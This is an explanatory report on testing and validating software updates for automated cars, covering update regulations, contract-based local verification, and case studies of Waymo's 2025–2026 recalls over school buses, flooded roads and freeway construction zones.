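| Ordinary driving | Look for false reactions | Look for needless slowing | Look for needless stops |
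| Monitors | Recalibrate those that use the component's internal values or outputs | Check that they do not conflict with the new rule | Measure delays and false alarms |

It is easy to overlook how retraining affects the monitors. The out-of-model-scope monitor in the runway experiment compared values inside the network with those from earlier correct detections. After retraining, the same values may mean something different, so the old limits may no longer separate correct outputs from errors.

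As with replays, a single run of each old scenario isn't enough. If an update raises a scenario's failure rate from 5% to 20%, there is still an 11% chance of running the new version ten times without a failure. The developer chose many of the old scenarios because of past failures, so a new estimate of the overall failure rate also requires fresh random scenarios.

The developer can then release the update to a small part of the fleet, but only frequent faults will show up quickly. If 5% of a fleet that drives 2 million miles a week receives the update, those cars drive 100,000 miles in the first week. If they have no failures that week, the developer can claim only that the failure rate is below about one per 33,000 miles, by the rule of three.

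UN Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to have an audited software update management system in countries that apply it, including those of the European Union. For each update, the manufacturer must identify the affected vehicles and dependent systems, record the software versions, and assess whether the update affects safety or any characteristic covered by the vehicle's approval. If the update affects the approval, the manufacturer must go back to the approval authority. The vehicle must accept only authentic updates, and if an installation fails, it must restore the previous version or enter a safe state.

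The 2023 standard ISO 24089 covers the engineering of software updates, from the organisation and its infrastructure to the update package and its distribution. Both documents require a controlled process, but neither specifies how many pedestrian scenarios a retrained detector has to pass. The manufacturer has to justify that number in its safety case.

### Is a local change really local?

Repeating every test after every update may be such a burden that developers postpone useful corrections. Zheng and colleagues argue that developers need not verify the complete system again if the new component fulfils the same contracts and passes on information with the same meaning. They would need to recheck only the affected contracts and the evidence that depends on them. The position paper contains no experiment, but the theorem by Mehmood and colleagues supports part of the argument because it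 holds for any learned controller.

The experiment by Li and colleagues shows how this reasoning can go wrong. Both perception components would have met a contract that required only a mapping score of at least 0.58, but the car could not drive with one of them. Zheng and colleagues would reply that such a contract is incomplete because it doesn't specify what the internal numbers mean. They acknowledge that a change at the boundary between components may invalidate several claims about the rest of the system.

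The disagreement therefore depends on whether developers can write down everything the other components rely on. Suppose the contract requires a detector to find a visible pedestrian in 99% of frames. The old detector misses single frames at random, and the tracking software bridges gaps of up to three frames. The new detector also meets the 99% requirement, but its misses come in runs of ten. At 20 frames per second, it therefore misses the pedestrian for half a second about every 50 seconds, which is too long for the tracker to bridge. The developer can add a limit on consecutive misses to the contract, but may not think of it until a test of the whole car reveals the problem.

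Local checks are most convincing when engineers can list the effects of a change, such as a corrected speed limit in a map, or when the changed component has a backup that does not rely on its output. After retraining a detector whose output the rest of the car uses, the developer has good reason to test the whole car again. Even a simple patch can have effects outside the software. If a car starts slowing down beside every parked van, the drivers behind it may follow more closely or overtake, and the contracts between the car's components do not cover how those drivers behave.

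## Case reports: Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, filed several recalls in 2025 and 2026 after its cars broke traffic rules or drove into danger. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must send NHTSA a report on the defect, the events that led to the recall and the remedy. Waymo owns all its cars and can change their software or permitted roads remotely, so they don't have to visit a workshop. It sometimes makes these changes weeks before it files the recall.

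Waymo wrote the three filings discussed here and doesn't describe a simulation in any of them. Readers can't tell from them whether engineers replayed the events, whether the simulation had covered the conditions, or whether Waymo widened the simulation's range afterwards. Waymo also left the form's separate field for the cause blank each time, although it explains part of the cause elsewhere. Much of the evidence on whether the remedies worked comes from school districts, regulators and journalists.

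### School buses

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo cars slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on too early. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes this to two parts of the software. An older feature keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified the waiting car as blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car on.

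Waymo doesn't give an example of a changed prediction or say whether the prediction method is a learned component. The new method might, for instance, have predicted more readily that a stopped bus was about to pull out. Even if this change made predictions more accurate on average, it would have activated the older feature in situations where that feature had previously stayed inactive. Waymo would have had to test the whole car beside a stopped school bus to expose the fault.

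The chronology below combines Waymo's dates with the start of the first federal inquiry. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) attributes that inquiry to media reports.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Most of the fleet receives the August release |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then proceeds before the stop arm retracts |
| October | Waymo's engineers investigate an increase in such events and find the cause |
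| 17 October | NHTSA opens its inquiry |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to release a fix outside the normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | All affected cars receive the fix |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |

Waymo's field monitoring identified the event of 22 September, but engineers established only later that it was the first known event with this cause. They found the fault by analysing how often cars passed buses with the stop arm extended. An increase in a rare event takes time to recognise. Suppose a fleet averages two such events a month. (This figure and other unsourced figures in this section are invented.) By chance alone, about one month in seven would have four or more events, and about one in 900 would have eight or more.

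People outside Waymo also noticed the problem. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that an Atlanta television station aired a video of a Waymo car driving around a school bus in September. School Transportation News dates a filmed passing to 22 September, the day of Waymo's first known event, though the two may be different incidents. Some school buses also have cameras that record vehicles passing an extended stop arm, so school districts can detect violations without the car's sensors.

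Waymo patched the software so that it no longer prioritizes moving out of another vehicle's way over standing still for a school bus. Waymo decided on the patch 38 days after the first known event and took another 18 days to install it in every car. At the 2 million miles a week that NPR cites, the fleet would have driven about 16 million miles in those eight weeks. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, the last of them on 14 November, during the roll-out.

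Austin's school district also wanted a fallback, and in a letter of 20 November it asked Waymo not to drive while children were getting on and off buses. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025) gives the hours as 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. All the cars had the patch by then, and Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT that he believed the updates had made them better than human drivers in this respect. The restriction would have removed more than eight hours of service a day, including both rush hours, but it would have worked even if Waymo's diagnosis was incomplete.

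The diagnosis appears to have been incomplete. The district told CBS News that Waymo had received its 20th Austin citation of the school year by 1 December. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the changed predictions, so the filing leaves at least eight unexplained. District officials counted at least five violations after Waymo said it had fixed the software, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, though some may have happened during the roll-out.

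Atlanta's school district knew of six more cases. Some reportedly date from May 2025, three months before the release that Waymo blames. If so, the changed prediction method cannot have caused them. Waymo maintains that this fault appeared only with the August release, but its engineers noticed an increase in violations, which implies its cars had occasionally passed school buses before.

### A wrong answer from Michigan

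On 12 January 2026, another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin, this time after a remote assistant answered its query. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, is examining the case. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the empty car approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still extended.

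The November patch could not have prevented this. The car had stopped correctly, and the design allowed one mistaken answer to send it on. A more cautious design would combine the answer with the car's own evidence. Suppose the car's sensors indicate a 90% chance that the bus's signals are active, and assistants answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

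(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 16%.

With a chance that high, the car should keep waiting or ask a second person, because another half-minute costs little.

Five human drivers passed the same bus. Waymo's Safety Board had considered how often human drivers do this when it decided on the recall, and Peña used human drivers as his standard. But that standard is low on a street where so many people break the law, and the comparison doesn't help engineers find out why a particular car failed to wait.

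In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall remedy worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that, according to NHTSA, most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the patch. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

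Both statements can be true, but they don't show how much the patch helped, because the periods before and after it differ in length. Suppose there were 30 violations in the nine weeks from mid-September to 17 November, and 40 in the 15 school weeks between then and mid-March. Most would have happened after the patch, even though the rate would have fallen from 3.3 to 2.7 a week. That would still be a poor result, because a patch that removed the main cause should have cut the rate almost to zero.

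Waymo has received no citations since March, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that the violations stopped. Waymo is cited only if somebody notices and reports a violation, and its first known event did not lead to a citation. The period also includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

### Flooding

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The defect was that on faster roads the car might slow for such water but not stop. The detector had worked, so retraining it or adding an out-of-distribution monitor would not have addressed the problem.

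Waymo doesn't explain why the car was not certain to stop. One possible reason is that a stationary car on a fast road may be hit from behind. Suppose one stop in 500 leads to a rear-end collision. Suppose also that in ordinary rain, one in 1,000 of the patches of water the car flags is actually too deep, and that half of those would make it lose control. Driving on slowly then carries a risk of 0.05%, compared with 0.2% for stopping. During a flash flood, one flagged patch in five might be too deep, which would raise the risk of driving on to 10%. Driving on slowly could therefore be safer than stopping in ordinary rain but much more dangerous in a flood.

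Waymo narrowed the ODD the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep the cars from driving at times and in places with an elevated risk of flooding on faster roads. It could apply these restrictions to all 3,791 affected vehicles after a single event, without finding out why the software had kept the car driving. Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall four days later.

The interim remedy changed where and when the cars could drive but not how they responded to deep water, although Electrek (2026) compared the recall to a smartphone update. Waymo told Transport Topics that it was working on additional software safeguards. In the meantime, a car that still met a flood on a fast road might respond as the one in San Antonio had.

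The April restrictions apparently did not keep the cars away from every flood. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. These may have been slower streets, which the April restrictions did not target. The weather controls may also have reacted too late, since a road can flood within minutes and stay flooded after the rain stops.

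It remains unclear whether Waymo has supplied a final remedy. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that the remedy was missing, and it required an amended report. Six months later, HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child Raises* still described Waymo as working on a technical fix, but it may have repeated older reports.

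### Freeway construction

Waymo's cars drove into closed parts of freeways in the spring of 2026 and again that autumn. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the spring events. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the autumn events, summarising a later filing.

| Events | What the cars did | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
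| One on 11 April and five on 19 April, Phoenix | Drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures and their response to them |
| Seven on 18 May, San Francisco Bay Area | Drove between cones into closed lanes with active construction | Restricted freeway driving again and updated the software from 16 June |
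| Eight from 1 October to 6 November, three more on 9 November | Entered closed freeway lanes | Withdrew from freeways, with no other remedy by late November |

The April measures did not prevent the May events in the Bay Area, where cars already on the freeway moved through a line of cones into the neighbouring lane. In the earlier Phoenix events, the cars had entered construction zones after failing to recognise signs on the ramps. Waymo attributes the Bay Area events to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. Fixing the first problem would mean changing the software's priorities, while fixing the second would mean improving its perception, perhaps through retraining.

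The June update addressed both. Waymo improved the recognition of construction zones, gave these zones more weight relative to other hazards, and made the cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. It also introduced measures outside the car, including better identification of planned works and more help from remote assistants. Waymo's first recall filing to NHTSA, on 17 June, only outlined this remedy, and neither that filing nor the later version describes the tests behind it. Waymo began to return to freeways on 25 June, nine days after the first cars received the update.

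If the autumn filing lists every closed-lane event after that date, the remedy seemed to work for 14 weeks. Eleven events then occurred within 40 days. The number of closures may have changed in the autumn, or the cars may have encountered layouts that the June update did not cover.

On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, banned Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard", according to CBS News. Three cars had entered active roadworks on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV stressed that these events came after Waymo's corrections in the spring. Waymo then suspended freeway service in other states too. It can return to California's freeways only once it shows the DMV that its corrections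 work.

Rivers writes that in the Interstate 280 event, the car drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. The event points to another gap. The June update improved the response to emergency vehicles when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone, but a car may not detect one when police slow traffic elsewhere on a freeway. A broader rule, such as never passing police vehicles that hold back traffic, would not depend on recognising a construction zone.

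### Many cars, one mistake

The 13 spring events happened on only three days. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same site, so these events are not 13 independent failures. This clustering undermines estimates that assume independence, such as the rule of three. A fleet can go months without a failure because its cars never encounter a difficult closure, and then have seven in a day.

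Clustering also gives the operator a chance to respond quickly. If the cars on each day entered the same construction zone, Waymo could have prevented up to ten of the 13 events by closing that stretch on every car's map after the first entry. It could have done this before finding the cause, but only if somebody had noticed the first entry in time. A car that doesn't recognise a construction zone may not report that it has entered one. Other evidence might reveal the entry, such as a road worker close to a lane where traffic normally moves at 60 mph, or a worried passenger. Elliot Slade, who was in a Waymo car that drove through a construction zone in May, told CBS News that he saw signs and lights while the car sped up.

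### When stopped cars block the streets

The operator can plan a fallback such as withdrawing cars from freeways, but a fallback inside the car can cause trouble when many cars use it at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stalled at traffic lights that had gone dark. According to HeadTopics, the cars blocked streets and held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes, and people had to retrieve at least 63 of them by hand. These figures come from an aggregator and need confirmation, but CBS News also lists the robotaxi shutdown during the power cut among Waymo's software problems.

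Stopping may be a reasonable response for a single car that can't interpret a junction. A power cut gives every car in the area the same reason to stop, so the developer can't assess the fallback by simulating one car at a time. The same is true if each car needs a person's help to continue. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once an hour, and ten assistants take half a minute per answer. The cars send about 17 requests a minute, and the assistants can answer 20. If a power cut makes each car ask again after only five minutes of driving, the assistants can't keep up. The average wait settles at 45 minutes, because the 1,000 cars then send exactly 20 requests a minute:

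1,000 / (5 + 45) = 20.

At any moment, 900 of the 1,000 cars are stopped. The cause in San Francisco may have been different, but the calculation shows why a fallback that works on ordinary days can fail during a citywide event.

A California State Assembly document quotes a warning that authorities probably learn of only a fraction of such stops by driverless cars in San Francisco. Most reports come from late at night, when few people are around to notice, and many people would not think to call 911. An operator's records should be more complete, since each car can store when it stopped and for how long.

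In October 2023, a human driver's car threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi in San Francisco run by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over to the side of the road. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the following month and changed the software so that a car would stay where it was in such a case. But Waymo's cars blocked traffic by standing still during the power cut, so developers can't treat either stopping or pulling over as safe in every situation.

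### Failed assumptions and the next event

The table compares the three Waymo recalls. The assumptions are inferences from the filings, since Waymo doesn't state them.

| | School buses | Flooding | Freeway construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption that failed | The rule about priority vehicles never moves a car that should wait for a school bus | Slowing down is enough when water may be too deep | The car recognises closures and gives them priority over other hazards |
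| Who noticed | Waymo's monitoring, and separately the press and school districts | Waymo, on the same day | Waymo reviewed the spring events within a day or so of the largest groups; the filing doesn't explain how it learned of them |
| First response | A patch, complete after eight weeks | Restrictions on the same day | Freeway restrictions and operational changes |
| Next events | More violations, at least one with a different cause | Cars entered flooded streets in May | Seven cars entered works through a line of cones |

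In all three cases, events of the same general kind occurred after the first response. A company can still count each response as a success if it defines the fault narrowly. The school-bus patch may have corrected the conflict between the two parts of the software, and the April measures may have stopped cars from ignoring ramp-closure signs. But any car that fails to wait can endanger a child getting off a bus, so the developer should judge a fix by all violations at school buses, whatever their cause, as well as by the fault it was meant to correct.

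In the school-bus and flooding cases, the cars detected the hazard and then made the wrong choice. Engineers can search for such faults without realistic camera images by setting the detector's output directly, as Sharifi and colleagues did. For these cases, the output could be "school bus, stop arm extended" or "deep water ahead". The freeway cases would also need tests with images, because Waymo suspects errors in recognition as well as in priorities.

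A fourth recall suggests that the same weakness can appear in several situations. On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed a recall over intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily hid the officer from view, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. The cars in the school-bus recall had also stopped correctly and then moved too soon. A developer who had treated the school-bus fault as one example of waiting cars moving too soon would have searched for other reasons this might happen, including an officer hidden by a lorry. The filings don't show whether Waymo did so.

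Recall filings also omit events that the company doesn't regard as the result of a defect. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school. Waymo told NHTSA about the collision that day and reported minor injuries, and the regulator opened an investigation. The collision almost exactly matches the use case of a person crossing from behind a parked car. To learn whether the car should have driven more slowly, investigators would need the speeds, the distances and the moment when its sensors first detected the child.

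The recalls mostly concern risk rather than injury. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or from the closed freeway lanes in the autumn, and the car in the San Antonio flood was empty. The company claimed in 2025 that its cars had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same cities. According to NPR, independent analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the view that the cars are safer than human drivers. Cars with a low overall crash rate can still fail repeatedly in one rare situation, because such failures barely affect the average.

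Waymo's experience may not carry over to the rest of the industry. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) calls the company the virtually undisputed leader in robotaxis. A company with more driverless miles has more opportunities to find faults, so fewer recalls at another operator would not prove that its software is better. Waymo also controls every car in its fleet and could restrict nearly 3,800 vehicles within a day. A manufacturer that sells automated cars to the public would have to disable a function its customers had paid for, possibly while some of them were using it.
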